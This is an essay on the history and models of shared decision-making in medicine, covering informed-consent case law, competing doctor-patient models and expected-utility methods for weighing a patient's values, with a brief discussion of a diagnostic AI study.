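# Shared decision-making in medicine as a model for expert AI advice

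## From paternalism to informed consent

Shared decision-making is a process in which a clinician and a patient reach a decision together, using the medical evidence and the patient's values. Several professional bodies in the United States and Europe now consider it the ideal for medical care. For most of medicine's history, doctors decided what to do and told patients only as much as they thought was good for them. During the twentieth century, courts required doctors to ask for consent and later to explain what the patient was consenting to. Writers on medical ethics began to press for joint decisions only in the 1980s. Shared decision-making now also matters for AI advisers, which are AI systems that give people information or recommendations about their own decisions, because these systems have begun to outperform doctors at some of the work on which doctors' authority rested.

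### Withholding the diagnosis

Doctors long withheld information from patients on principle. *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), a report by the US President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine, quotes Hippocratic advice that recommends "concealing most things from the patient while you are attending to him". According to the British Medical Journal editorial *Talking to patients about cancer*, the French physician Samuel de Sorbière considered telling patients the truth in 1672, but thought it might seriously jeopardise medical practice and concluded that the idea would not catch on. A few doctors objected to deception, the best known being the nineteenth-century American Worthington Hooker. The encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* notes that Hooker worried about what lying did to society and to medical institutions, but never proposed that doctors should ask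 patients for permission.

Doctors still habitually withheld information from patients in 1960. *Telling the patient* (1995) describes a hospital ward round that year led by Paul Wood, then the leading British cardiologist. When a student mentioned an enlarged heart at the bedside, Wood asked whether the student would like to have one, then ordered the student not to say it in front of the patient. Doctors at the time called a cancer a lump and did not tell patients their blood pressure readings.

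In 1961, the American physician Donald Oken surveyed doctors by questionnaire, and 90% of those who answered preferred not to tell a cancer patient the diagnosis. Novack and colleagues (1979), in *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, gave the same questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital. Of the 264 who replied, 97% preferred to tell. Doctors who favoured telling may have been more likely to reply, so the exact figure is uncertain, but there is little doubt that attitudes had shifted towards telling patients. Even if every doctor who did not reply opposed telling, about 37% of the staff would have favoured it, compared with 10% of Oken's respondents.

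Novack and colleagues reported that, in both surveys, clinical experience was the main influence on doctors' policies. Doctors can hardly have learned from experience both that patients are better off not knowing and that they are better off knowing, so their medical observations were probably mixed with moral judgement.

The older attitude is usually called paternalism, which means deciding for a person, or steering them, for their own good without regard to their own choice. A surgeon who calls a tumour a lump so that the patient will not be frightened and refuse the operation is acting paternalistically. According to CancerNetwork, patient benefit and medical benefit were identical concepts in the paternalistic model. If they were identical, a doctor who knew the medicine would already know the right decision, and the patient would have little to add.

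George J. Annas cites a 1982 national survey in which 96% of Americans said they would want to be told if they had cancer, and 85% said they would want a realistic estimate of how long they had to live, even if their type of cancer usually kills within a year. By then, most doctors were willing to disclose the diagnosis but not the prognosis. Only 13% of the physicians surveyed said they would give a patient with advanced lung cancer a straight statistical answer. Another 28% would say that they could not tell, but that most people live no longer than a year.

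### What the courts added

English common law had long treated an unwanted touch as battery, even if the motive was kind, and it made no exception for doctors outside emergencies. A surgeon therefore needed the patient's agreement, but naming the procedure or roughly describing it was usually enough to make that agreement valid.

Judge Benjamin Cardozo gave the rule its most famous wording in 1914, in *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital*, writing that every adult of sound mind "has a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". The President's Commission pointed out that, despite its fame, the case had nothing to do with how much information a patient needs, and that the patient lost.

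Cardozo's "sound mind" developed into the modern concept of capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Capacity depends on the decision, so a patient with dementia may be able to refuse a blood test but unable to weigh the risks of heart surgery. The Commission describes a hard case in which a man with great plans for the future has a heart attack in the middle of a poker game and refuses to go to hospital because he wants to play out his hand. It is doubtful whether his choice serves anything he cares about.

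Under the rule in *Schloendorff*, a patient could consent while knowing almost nothing. *Salgo v. Leland Stanford Jr. University Board of Trustees* (1957), a California decision, began to change that. Childress and Childress (2020), in *What Does the Evolution From Informed Consent to Shared Decision Making Teach*, credit it with adding the crucial adjective "informed". It was one of a series of cases in which patients said they would have refused a procedure had they known the risks. In *Salgo* the procedure was an X-ray examination of the aorta, the body's main artery. The Kansas Supreme Court set out the duty to disclose more fully in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960). It started from a premise of "thorough-going self-determination", yet measured the duty by what a reasonable doctor would disclose in the same circumstances. Similar claims then reached the highest courts of most states, and most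 states came to treat poor disclosure as a form of negligence.

Through these cases, informed consent came to mean a patient's voluntary authorisation of a treatment after the doctor has explained what matters to the choice. For example, a patient gives informed consent by agreeing to a back operation after being told that it carries a small chance of paralysis. The definition leaves open who decides what matters, which became the next subject of dispute.

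Jerry Canterbury, a young man with back pain, suffered paralysis after the surgeon William Spence operated on his spine. Spence conceded that paralysis follows perhaps 1% of such operations but, according to the Valley News, had warned Canterbury only of "weakness". Under the professional standard, Canterbury would have needed medical experts to testify that doctors customarily mention the risk. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected that requirement. Queensborough Community College's *Rights, Truth and Consent* lists the court's reasons: the supposed custom might not exist, letting doctors choose what to reveal conflicts with the patient's autonomy, and the rule serves the profession that sets it.

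The judges replaced custom with a test of materiality. A doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's situation, would probably give it some weight when deciding about the treatment. The two standards can give opposite results for the same 1% risk of paralysis. A surgeon who follows custom owes the patient no warning if other surgeons rarely mention the risk. Under the materiality test, the surgeon must disclose it, because someone with back pain would plainly want to know about it before agreeing to an operation, and a jury can see this without medical training.

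Six years later, in *David E. Henderson, Appellant, v. Louis Milobsky* (1978), the same court described Cardozo's right over one's own body as the "root premise" of the duty to disclose. That premise is a legal form of autonomy, which means governing one's own life by one's own values. Writers differ on whether this means control, self-understanding or critical reflection. A patient exercises autonomy in this sense when they hear that knee surgery has a 30% chance of reducing the pain and almost no chance of ending it, and decide to live with the knee as it is.

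Most US states did not initially adopt the patient's standard. By 1982, the Commission counted 26 states using the professional standard and 9 using the patient's standard, partly because medical societies had lobbied state legislatures during the malpractice insurance crisis of the mid-1970s. The patient's standard also fell short of its own reasoning, because it was based on a reasonable person rather than the actual patient. In 1982, the North Carolina Supreme Court criticized a related objective test, used to decide whether a warning would have changed the patient's decision, for failing people with "fears, apprehensions, religious beliefs, or superstitions outside the mainstream of society". Most courts accepted this drawback because injured patients testify about their past choices with hindsight and with money at stake, and judges did not want verdicts to depend on such testimony.

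The change took longer in Britain, where the House of Lords left disclosure mostly to medical opinion in *Sidaway* (1985). Defence lawyers were probably more comfortable with that result than claimants' lawyers, according to the commentary *R.I.P. Sidaway*. The UK Supreme Court changed the law in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which tends to produce large babies and brings a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during a vaginal delivery. Her doctor did not mention the risk. Complications followed, and her son has serious disabilities. According to the Legal Action Group's summary of the case, the doctor did not mention the risk because most women who heard of it chose a caesarean, which the doctor thought was not in their interests.

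The case is unusually clear because the doctor knew the risk, knew that it would change most women's minds, and stayed silent for that reason. On the patient's standard, the fact that it would change most women's minds is close to proof that the risk was material. The PNBA's note on *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* explains that the seven justices held that what a doctor should discuss is a question of patient autonomy, to be decided by courts and not by medical experts. Doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and alternative treatments, though the same court later held in *McCulloch* (2023) that professional opinion determines which alternatives are reasonable.

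### Consenting to someone else's plan

The right to hear the risks and refuse treatment is valuable, but it does not give the patient a part in choosing the treatment. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation for a slipped disc and describes the dangers accurately, and the patient signs the consent form. The patient has authorised the plan, but medication and bed rest was also a reasonable option, and nobody asked how the patient would feel about it. The President's Commission gave the example of a patient with this condition who prefers surgery, despite its greater risks, because earlier spells in bed brought on depression. Another patient may prefer medication and bed rest. This is a preference-sensitive decision, meaning a choice between medically reasonable options in which the best one depends on what the patient cares about. Choosing an antibiotic for a sore throat is mostly not a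 decision of this kind. Two-thirds of the doctors in the Commission's survey said that whether to continue aggressive treatment, after it had already failed in a patient with spreading cancer, depended mainly on personal values and was not a scientific question.

Informed consent is supposed to cover alternatives as well as risks, but in practice it seldom did. When the Commission's pollsters asked physicians what the term meant, 14% mentioned alternative treatments and 9% mentioned the patient making a choice or stating a preference. Two psychiatrists working for the Commission, Paul Appelbaum and Loren Roth, observed hospital wards and found that staff hardly ever presented alternatives. The patients they interviewed were mainly trying "to find out what was being selected for them and why". Appelbaum and Roth saw far more of the junior doctors than of the senior ones, who usually handled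 the talk before major surgery, so their findings probably make consent for major surgery look worse than it was. They also found that refusals on these wards usually resulted from too little information, which counts against the old argument that doctors should stay silent because full information frightens patients into refusing treatment they need.

Informed consent law focuses too narrowly on whether doctors disclosed particular risks, partly because of how cases reach court. Only injured patients sue, and they sue over the specific risk that injured them. The court then asks whether the doctor mentioned that risk, and has little reason to examine the rest of the conversation. Hospitals responded with consent forms, which prove little more than that the patient signed them.

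Jay Katz, a psychiatrist who taught at Yale Law School, made the most thorough version of this criticism. He argued that courts had imposed little more than a duty to warn, so doctors still talked at patients as they always had. In *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient* (1984), which Childress and Childress quote, he called for an end to "the history of silence with respect to patient participation" and for doctor and patient to share "the burdens of decision". He cared more about their whole conversation than about whether the doctor had made a particular disclosure. He thought doctors would find this very hard, partly because they were used to acknowledging uncertainty in principle but acting as if there were none. He also accepted that some patients might not want such a relationship.

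The President's Commission drew on Katz's earlier work, and its report is widely regarded as the founding document of shared decision-making. The commissioners wrote that valid consent is "a process of shared decisionmaking based upon mutual respect and participation". They rejected both paternalism and the view that a doctor is a technician who carries out the patient's orders. In their view, patients could not insist on treatment outside accepted practice, but they could let the doctor decide if they understood that the decision was theirs. At the time, 72% of the public said they preferred to decide jointly with their physician, while 88% of physicians believed that patients wanted the doctor to choose for them.

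The commissioners gave two reasons for leaving the choice with the patient. The first is practical, because the patient is usually the best judge of which outcome suits their own life. The second is respect. Even if "an expert (or a computer)" could choose better, they wrote, someone who selects a person's treatment without being asked does not show that person proper respect.

### Diagnosis by machine

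In 1982 the computer in that sentence was hypothetical. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, which it announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated encounters. The doctor or AI system chooses which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis, while a separate language model holds the case file and releases findings on request.

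EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of these cases. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, without the specialist teams available in a hospital, but the gap in diagnostic accuracy is large and appears on ordinary cases as well as rare ones. Microsoft now plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

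The study compared each diagnosis with an expected one, which did not depend on what the patient hoped for or feared. No simulated patient had to choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one, and no score depended on whether the treatment suited the patient. An AI adviser could do very well on such a test and still repeat the mistake of Nadine Montgomery's doctor, who judged the risk correctly but decided for her how much it should matter.

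## Shared decision-making and its division of labour

Advocates of shared decision-making would have let Montgomery decide how much the risk mattered and expected her doctor to help. They agree less about what that help may include. A doctor can give a patient the figures, draw out what the patient cares about, or argue that the patient ought to care about something else. The further a doctor goes, the more useful the advice may become, but the greater the danger that the doctor makes the decision.

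### What makes a decision shared

The most widely cited definition comes from three Canadian researchers. Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997), in *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter*, complained that other writers had used the term loosely, and proposed four conditions:

1. At least two people take part, the doctor and the patient.
2. Both share information.
3. Both take steps to build a consensus about the preferred treatment.
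4. They reach an agreement on the treatment to implement.

The three researchers had life-threatening illness in mind, where several treatments exist and nobody can be sure how any of them will turn out. A patient with a rash and a simple remedy for it has no pressing need for all this, according to Charles, Whelan and Gafni (1999), in *What do we mean by partnership in making decisions about treatment?*

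The fourth condition requires doctor and patient to endorse going ahead with the treatment, but they need not both believe it is the best one. Other definitions of shared decision-making do not require agreement. In *Shared Decision Making, Paternalism and Patient Choice*, Sandman and Munthe (2009) noted that two people could meet the listed conditions without giving each other any reasons, although Charles and her colleagues expected them to discuss the options.

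Informed consent requires less than shared decision-making. A patient can validly authorise an operation when information has gone only from doctor to patient, but that decision is not shared.

Consumer choice fails the definition because the doctor takes no part in deliberating or deciding. Charles and colleagues split a treatment decision into exchanging information, deliberating and deciding. In their informed model, the doctor supplies the information but has no legitimate stake in the choice, and the patient does the rest alone. In the shared model, both take part in every stage, and the doctor also says which treatment he or she would prefer and why. Sandman and Munthe describe a more extreme "pure consumer" arrangement, in which the patient sets the goal and orders the treatment. Patients have less power under the informed model, because the profession still decides which treatments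 are offered.

*Shared Decision Making* (Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues, 2012) gives doctors three steps for running the conversation. In "choice talk" the doctor makes sure the patient knows there is a choice. In "option talk" the doctor describes the options in more detail. In "decision talk" the doctor helps the patient work out what matters most and decide.

A man might see his doctor because his enlarged prostate wakes him several times a night. The doctor first tells him he can leave it alone, take tablets or have an operation. The doctor then compares how much relief each option usually brings and its possible side effects, including sexual ones, and asks how much the broken sleep bothers him compared with those side effects. He may have arrived wanting the operation because his brother had it, which Elwyn and colleagues would call his initial preference. They want the conversation to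 replace it with an informed preference, which may still be for the operation.

Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, revised the steps after consulting 19 clinicians and researchers, running a wider survey and polling 316 practising doctors. They replaced choice talk with "team talk", partly because people found "choice" and "option" too similar, and partly because patients who hear that they have a choice may fear that the doctor will leave them alone with it. The doctor now begins by offering support and asking about the patient's goals. One person consulted objected that a draft had lost sight of the decision to be made, so the final version has the doctor point out the choice during team talk. Of the doctors polled, 67% found the model easy to understand and 59% thought it could help in practice. Patients had little influence on the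 model, and only 7 of the 153 people who completed the wider survey gave their role as patient.

### Facts from the doctor, values from the patient

The usual reason for involving both doctor and patient in a decision is that each has knowledge the other lacks. The bioethicist Dan Brock and the physician Steven Wartman gave this reason in 1990, in a passage that Emanuel and Emanuel quote in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992). Physicians bring "their medical training, knowledge, and expertise", while patients bring "knowledge of their own subjective aims and values". Suppose a cancer drug would improve a violinist's chance of survival but might leave the fingers numb. The oncologist can estimate the chances of both outcomes, but only the violinist knows how much playing matters to them. Under this division of labour, the expert supplies the evidence and the person advised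 supplies the values.

David Eddy, a physician who wrote about how doctors make decisions, drew the distinction more sharply in the same year, in an essay that later appeared in Catalan as *Anatomia d'una decisió* (2011). He divided every treatment decision into two steps, estimating the outcomes of each option and then comparing how desirable those outcomes are. Eddy regarded the estimate as a question of fact, on which open-minded people with the same evidence should be able to agree, and the comparison as a matter of personal preference, on which they need not agree.

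Eddy's example is Mrs Smith, a healthy 55-year-old who is considering breast screening. From the trials available at the time, he estimated that five years of screening would prevent about 15 deaths from breast cancer among 10,000 women like her. About 1,000 of them would have a false alarm, and the radiation would add a cancer risk of less than 1 in 200,000 for each woman. After this first step, Mrs Smith must judge whether preventing the 15 deaths is worth the 1,000 false alarms. Her judgment may depend on how much she dreads cancer and how much she dreads an unnecessary biopsy. Another woman, Mrs Brown, may decide differently with the same figures. Eddy thought both women would be right, because "'correct' is defined separately for each woman".

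Eddy also quotes Nancy Reagan, who chose a mastectomy instead of having the lump removed and then several weeks of radiation. Some doctors thought she had gone too far. She answered that the choice would have been wrong for some women but was right for her, and that she might have decided differently if she had been single and 20 years younger.

Eddy allowed exceptions for patients who are misinformed, such as those who insist on antibiotics for a virus, and for choices that are illegal or endanger the public. Patients could also hand the decision to the doctor. He did not think that practising doctors could do the factual step well, because he thought they lacked the time and training to analyse dozens of studies. He wanted specialists to do the analysis and pass on the results, so the expert on the facts would often be someone other than the patient's doctor.

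Charles and colleagues cite Eddy as a spokesman for the informed model, and they use the phrase "division of labour" for that model, not for shared decision-making. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects what a doctor may do once the patient has the facts. Eddy held that nobody should persuade an accurately informed woman to change her mind. Brock and Wartman wanted doctors to try when a choice looked irrational, meaning that it served the patient's own aims less well than another available choice would, as Lagay (2001) explains in *Physicians' Responsibility in the Face of Patients' Irrational Decisions*. An example is a patient who wants a long and healthy life but keeps putting off a test for fear of the result. The doctor should try to find out why the patient is refusing and argue against the refusal, but must respect the choice if the patient is competent and only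 coercion would change it. Under this rule, the patient still sets the aims, and the doctor questions only whether the choice serves them.

In *The ideal of shared decision making between physicians and patients*, first published in 1991, Brock (1993) called the division a reasonable "rough guide to practice" that will usually lead to sound decisions, but "too simplistic" as an ideal. Among other things, he doubted whether doctors can state the facts without bringing in their own values. Eddy's example gives some support to that doubt. The four trials Eddy relied on found 15, 9, 1 and 11 fewer deaths per 10,000 women, and he used the highest figure. He admitted that imperfect evidence makes some subjective judgement unavoidable even in the factual step.

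### Four doctors and one patient

The physicians Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel focused on the patient's part in the division of labour. They thought much of the argument about doctors and patients rested on the unstated assumption that patients already know what they value. To make this assumption explicit, they described four models of the doctor-patient relationship. All four give patients some kind of autonomy, so appealing to autonomy alone cannot settle which is best.

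| Model | The patient's values | The doctor's duty | The patient's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and shared with the doctor | Promote the patient's well-being, whatever the patient currently prefers | Assent, now or later, to what the doctor thinks best |
| Informative | Defined, fixed and known to the patient | Give the facts and carry out the patient's choice | Control over medical care |
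| Interpretive | Half-formed and often in conflict | Give the facts, help the patient work out their values, and carry out the choice | Self-understanding |
| Deliberative | Open to revision through moral discussion | Give the facts, argue for the most admirable health-related values, and carry out the choice | Moral self-development |

The Emanuels then describe the same patient seeing each of the four doctors. She is 43 and recently divorced, and has gone back to work as a legal aide to support herself. Surgeons have found a 3.5-centimetre breast cancer that has not reached the lymph nodes, and scans show no sign of it elsewhere. By the medical knowledge of 1992, she has two decisions to make. The first is whether to have the whole breast removed, or to have only the lump removed and then have radiation. Ten-year survival is about 80% either way. The second is whether to have chemotherapy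 as well, and the studies on that conflict.

The paternalistic doctor tells the patient that removing the lump and giving radiation is the better option, and has already asked the radiation therapist to see her. The doctor says she should also have chemotherapy, because "a few months of hardship now are worth the potential added years". The doctor offers this as medical advice, but the evidence cannot show that the hardship is worth it to a newly divorced woman who has to earn a living.

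The informative doctor tells her much more, including the survival figures, the 30% to 40% chance that the cancer will return in the breast if she skips radiation, the conflicting results on chemotherapy, and the trials she could join. The doctor makes no recommendation but offers more information if she wants it.

The interpretive doctor gives similar information, then asks about the patient's life and tries to put into words what she seems to want. The doctor suggests that fighting the cancer is important to her, but so are a healthy self-image and time outside the hospital. The doctor thinks these priorities favour radiation without chemotherapy, because she has too much else to cope with to spend months on a treatment of doubtful benefit. The doctor then asks whether this understanding is right and offers to talk again in a few days.

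The deliberative doctor also begins with the facts and the patient's values, but then tells her that she should have radiation and join a chemotherapy trial. The doctor says the trial would give her excellent care and help women who develop breast cancer in the future, just as earlier volunteers made it possible for her to keep her breast. The doctor adds that someone else runs the trial, so the patient would have to see another specialist.

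The Emanuels concede that these speeches may seem contrived, "even caricatures". Still, the three doctors who make a recommendation all favour radiation and saving the breast. They disagree about chemotherapy, where the evidence is weakest and the choice depends most on the patient's values. One recommends it, another advises against it, and the third recommends that she join the trial.

### How far a doctor should persuade

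The Emanuels charged that many writers who used the phrase "shared decision-making" were describing the informative model under another name. If the doctor brings only facts and the patient brings all the values, the patient still decides alone, however much they talk. The charge fits Eddy, who wrote that ideally doctors "are not even in the picture". It also seems to fit Woolf (1997), an editorial titled *Shared Decision-making* whose subtitle argues for "letting patients decide which choice is best". It is less fair to Brock and Wartman, who expected doctors to argue with patients whose choices defeated the patients' own aims. The President's Commission, another target, had expressly refused to treat the doctor as a technician.

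Emanuel and Emanuel argue that the informative model fails mainly because people are often unsure what they want. People also have what philosophers call second-order desires, or desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be free of the craving. A doctor who only carries out the stated preference does not help the smoker decide between the two. The informative doctor also cannot make a recommendation, for fear of competing with the patient for control, even though most people think a good doctor gives advice based on knowledge of both medicine and the patient.

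The interpretive model avoids this difficulty but has others. Few doctors have the skill or the time to reconstruct a stranger's values, and a hurried doctor may attribute his or her own values to the patient. A frightened patient may accept this account of their values because it sounds plausible. Under this model, doctors also cannot criticise what a patient values, yet people expect doctors to tell patients to stop smoking and to urge those with HIV to protect their partners.

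For these reasons the Emanuels prefer the deliberative model. They argue mainly that autonomy takes more than choosing freely from a full list of options. A person must also examine their values, decide whether those values are worth having, and then act on them, and discussion with a doctor helps with this. The Emanuels also argue that doctors' values already affect care, since pregnant women choose obstetricians partly for their attitude to prenatal testing and patients leave doctors whose approach they dislike. They deny that the model is paternalism in disguise, because the doctor persuades but does not impose. They cite Plato's contrast between the doctor who gives orders to slaves and the doctor who treats free people and prescribes nothing until he has persuaded them.

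The argument from autonomy is the strongest of these, but it does not show that the doctor should be the one to help. The Emanuels themselves write that people revise their values in conversation with others "who know us well". A specialist who met the patient last week does not know her well, and the patient might do better to talk to a sister, or to a friend who has been through a divorce.

Other objections, which the Emanuels set out, concern the doctor's standing to advise patients on their values. Medical training does not teach anyone how much health should count against work, family or faith, and doctors disagree about this as much as everyone else. A patient's treatment might therefore depend on which doctor was on duty. Most patients also go to a doctor to get well, not to have their values examined.

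The deliberative model can also slide into the paternalism it was supposed to replace. The woman with breast cancer has just heard from her doctor that a trial would help future patients, though nothing in the case suggests that she had mentioned helping them. She is frightened and depends on this doctor, and saying no might now feel selfish. She keeps the right to refuse, but the doctor has made refusing harder by introducing one of the doctor's own values. The Emanuels concede that deliberative doctors may occasionally lapse into paternalism, and they call for better training and enough paid time to discuss values properly. Those proposals are reasonable, but more time also gives a determined doctor more opportunity to pressure the patient.

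The Emanuels allow exceptions to the deliberative model. They accept paternalism in an emergency, when waiting for consent could cause irreversible harm. The informative model may suit a walk-in clinic, where doctor and patient meet once. They also describe a 65-year-old woman who had firmly decided against more chemotherapy if her leukaemia returned. It returns a few months before the birth of her first grandchild, and she no longer knows what she wants. In her case they would have the doctor use the interpretive model, because both of her conflicting wishes are clearly her own.

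A doctor can give advice without trying to improve the patient's values. The American physicians Timothy Quill and Howard Brody defended this kind of advice in *Physician Recommendations and Patient Autonomy* (1996). They criticised an "independent choice" model, in which doctors present options and odds but withhold their experience and recommendations to avoid influencing the patient. They argued that this model confuses independence with autonomy, because a patient who decides without anyone's influence may understand the decision less well and be no better able to govern their own life. In their alternative, "enhanced autonomy", the doctor and patient exchange views and openly negotiate their disagreements, and the patient makes the final choice.

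A doctor could give the woman with breast cancer such a recommendation by mentioning how much she wanted to keep working and telling her that most patients in her position had found the months of chemotherapy harder than they expected. She would learn something the survival figures left out, and she could reply that the doctor had overestimated how much work mattered to her. It would be harder for her to correct a recommendation based on values the doctor thinks she should have. But the difference is one of degree, because an experienced doctor can make almost any option sound unattractive.

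### What exactly doctor and patient share

Sandman and Munthe thought the word "shared" obscured the difference between taking part in the reasoning and making the decision. A doctor may listen, sympathise and comfort, and so share a good deal with the patient, without any of this changing the decision. They compared such a doctor to the kindly paternalist of the "good" old days.

Sandman and Munthe's clearest example concerns an oncologist, Leila, and a patient with breast cancer, Sara. Leila asks Sara what she would prefer and then decides on a mastectomy, which is what Sara wanted. Sara has no further say and has not authorised Leila to decide for her. Sandman and Munthe consider this paternalistic even though Sara gets her preferred treatment. On their account, a decision that benefits a patient is paternalistic if the patient took no part in making it and had not authorised the other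 person to make it alone. A patient can therefore delegate a decision without being treated paternalistically, provided the delegation is informed and voluntary and the patient can take it back.

They then distinguish nine ways of sharing. In three, the doctor decides. The doctor may use what the patient says to pick a treatment that will fit the patient's life, may try to satisfy the patient's preferences, or may argue the matter through with the patient before deciding. In four others, the patient decides, with increasing help: facts alone, then an interpretation of the patient's wishes, then the doctor's opinion, then a full discussion. The doctor and patient decide together only in the remaining two. So in most of what people call shared decision-making, one person can keep the final say, and that person may be the doctor.

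They think the most important factor is whether the doctor and patient both have to give reasons and be willing to reconsider their own goals. They call this "high-level dynamics". A doctor who favours the treatment with the longest survival may learn that the patient would have to give up caring for a disabled son, and conclude that survival was the wrong goal. The patient may learn that a feared side effect is usually brief. Their ideal is a joint decision in which both agree, after such a discussion, that one option is best.

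Charles and colleagues suggested that doctor and patient could negotiate when their views were far apart. Sandman and Munthe reject negotiation if it means bargaining like a customer and a car dealer. The doctor has the knowledge and controls access to treatment, while the patient is ill and can only accept the offer or go home. Bargaining also gives neither of them a reason to reconsider what they want, and a doctor should not be willing to trade away professional standards for a concession.

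When the doctor and patient still disagree after discussion, Sandman and Munthe favour a compromise that the doctor leads. Suppose a patient with heart failure refuses the most effective combination of drugs because of the side effects. The doctor may press for it, within limits, and then settle for a weaker combination that the patient will actually take. The doctor must be open about applying pressure, and should tell the patient that the compromise is not what the doctor would have chosen. Much of the argument is about adherence, since a treatment does no good if the patient abandons it after a week.

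The compromise allows doctors to persuade patients by "riding on the authority of the white coat". Telling patients about this pressure does not remove it, and a patient who gives in to a doctor's status has not been given a reason to agree. Sandman and Munthe acknowledge that anyone who has a demanding standard for respecting autonomy should prefer a full discussion after which the patient decides. That alternative keeps nearly everything they value in sharing, including the doctor's arguments, and the patient with heart failure could still choose the weaker drugs after hearing them.

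## Combining an expert's probabilities with a patient's values

Eddy's two steps, estimating the outcomes and then judging how desirable they are, correspond to the two inputs of an older formula. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed it in the 1940s, as part of a theory of how to choose when nobody can be sure what will happen. For each option, multiply the probability of every possible outcome by a number for how good that outcome would be for the person choosing, and add up the results:

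EU(option) = sum of p(outcome) × u(outcome)

Here p is the probability of an outcome and u is its utility, which usually runs from 0 for death to 1 for full health. EU is the option's expected utility, and the best option has the highest EU. Under the division of labour, the expert supplies p and the patient supplies u. The economists Bundorf and Polyakova (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Healthcare*, call the two inputs "prediction" and "preferences" and expect AI to help more with the first than the second.

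O'Brien (1986), in *What Are My Chances Doctor?*, takes an example from a textbook on clinical decisions. A patient has gangrene in one leg. The surgeon can amputate below the knee now, an operation that 99% of patients survive, or wait. If the surgeon waits, there is a 70% chance that the leg will heal completely and a 30% chance that the gangrene will spread and the surgeon will have to amputate above the knee, which only 90% of patients survive. On survival alone, operating now is better, at 99% against 97%.

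Suppose the patient gives life after the lower amputation a utility of 0.9 and life after the higher one 0.8. Operating now scores 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. Waiting scores 0.7 for the chance of a cure plus 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 for the chance of the higher amputation, or about 0.92, so this patient should wait. Another patient might expect to cope well without the lower leg and give that outcome 0.95. Operating now then scores 0.94 and is the better choice, even though the surgeon's probabilities haven't changed.

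### How to measure a utility

Few people could say offhand whether life without a natural voice is worth 0.6 or 0.8. Researchers therefore ask people to make imaginary choices and work out the number from the answers. In the standard gamble, a person chooses between living in some state of ill health for certain and gambling on a treatment that will either cure or kill. For someone facing the loss of the larynx, or voice box, the question might run:

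> You can live for ten years without your natural voice. Or you can take a treatment that will either give you ten years in full health or kill you at once. How high would the chance of success have to be before you found it hard to choose?

If the answer is 80%, the utility of life without natural speech is 0.8, because the person has judged it equal in value to a gamble worth 0.8 × 1 (full health) + 0.2 × 0 (death) = 0.8. Someone who dreaded losing their voice more would accept a greater risk of death to avoid it, and so give a lower number.

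Interviewers usually reach the answer in steps. In *Patient Perspectives of Quality Compared to Quantity of Life Regarding Orbital Exenteration*, a study of an operation that removes the eye and the tissue around it, interviewers asked patients to choose between ten certain years of life after the operation and a drug that would spare them the operation but carried a 90% risk of death. They then lowered the risk ten percentage points at a time until the patient could not decide.

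The time trade-off, which George Torrance and colleagues developed at McMaster University in Canada, replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. Healthcare Economist's *Standard gamble time trade off and visual analog scale* (2015) gives the case of a 65-year-old man who can expect to live another 15 years with artificial speech. The question to him might run:

> You have 15 years to live, and you will speak with an artificial voice. How many years in full health would be just as good?

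If he answers 12 years, the utility is 12 divided by 15, or 0.8. If he answers 9, it is 0.6.

### Surgery or radiation for cancer of the larynx

The following figures are invented. A patient has cancer of the larynx. Surgery offers a 60% chance of survival, but it removes the larynx and with it the patient's natural speech. Radiation offers a 40% chance of survival and preserves natural speech. Survival with natural speech has a utility of 1, survival without it has a utility of u, and death has a utility of 0.

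Surgery then scores 0.60 × u, and radiation scores 0.40 × 1, or 0.40. Surgery is better only if u is greater than 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67. For a patient whose u is 0.8, surgery is better because it scores 0.48. For a patient whose u is 0.6, radiation is better because surgery scores only 0.36.

Now suppose that new evidence lowers survival after surgery to 55%. The threshold rises to 0.40 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.73.

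| Utility of life without natural speech | Surgery, 60% survive | Surgery, 55% survive | Radiation, 40% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.385 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The new evidence doesn't change the best treatment for the patients at 0.8 and 0.6, but the patient at 0.7 should switch from surgery to radiation, even though that patient cares about speech as much as before. A doctor who knew only the survival figures could not tell which of the three should switch.

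### Asking people to make the trade

Barbara McNeil and her colleagues at Harvard first tried this approach on lung cancer. For *Fallacy of the five year survival in lung cancer* (McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker, 1978), they interviewed patients who were fit for surgery but could have radiation instead. According to O'Brien, surgery offered at best a 33% chance of living five years and radiation a 21% chance, so a doctor who looked only at five-year survival would operate. But the operation killed 10% of patients, and for about the first two years, more patients were alive after radiation than after surgery.

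The choice therefore depended on how much patients valued the near future compared with later years. The researchers measured this by asking patients about gambles on length of life. Suppose a treatment offers an even chance of 50 more years or immediate death, an average of 25 years. Someone who would accept 15 certain years instead is risk-averse, because they give up ten years of average life to avoid the gamble. The patients with lung cancer were very averse to any risk of immediate death. When McNeil and colleagues combined the patients' answers with the survival figures, radiation was the better treatment for several patients.

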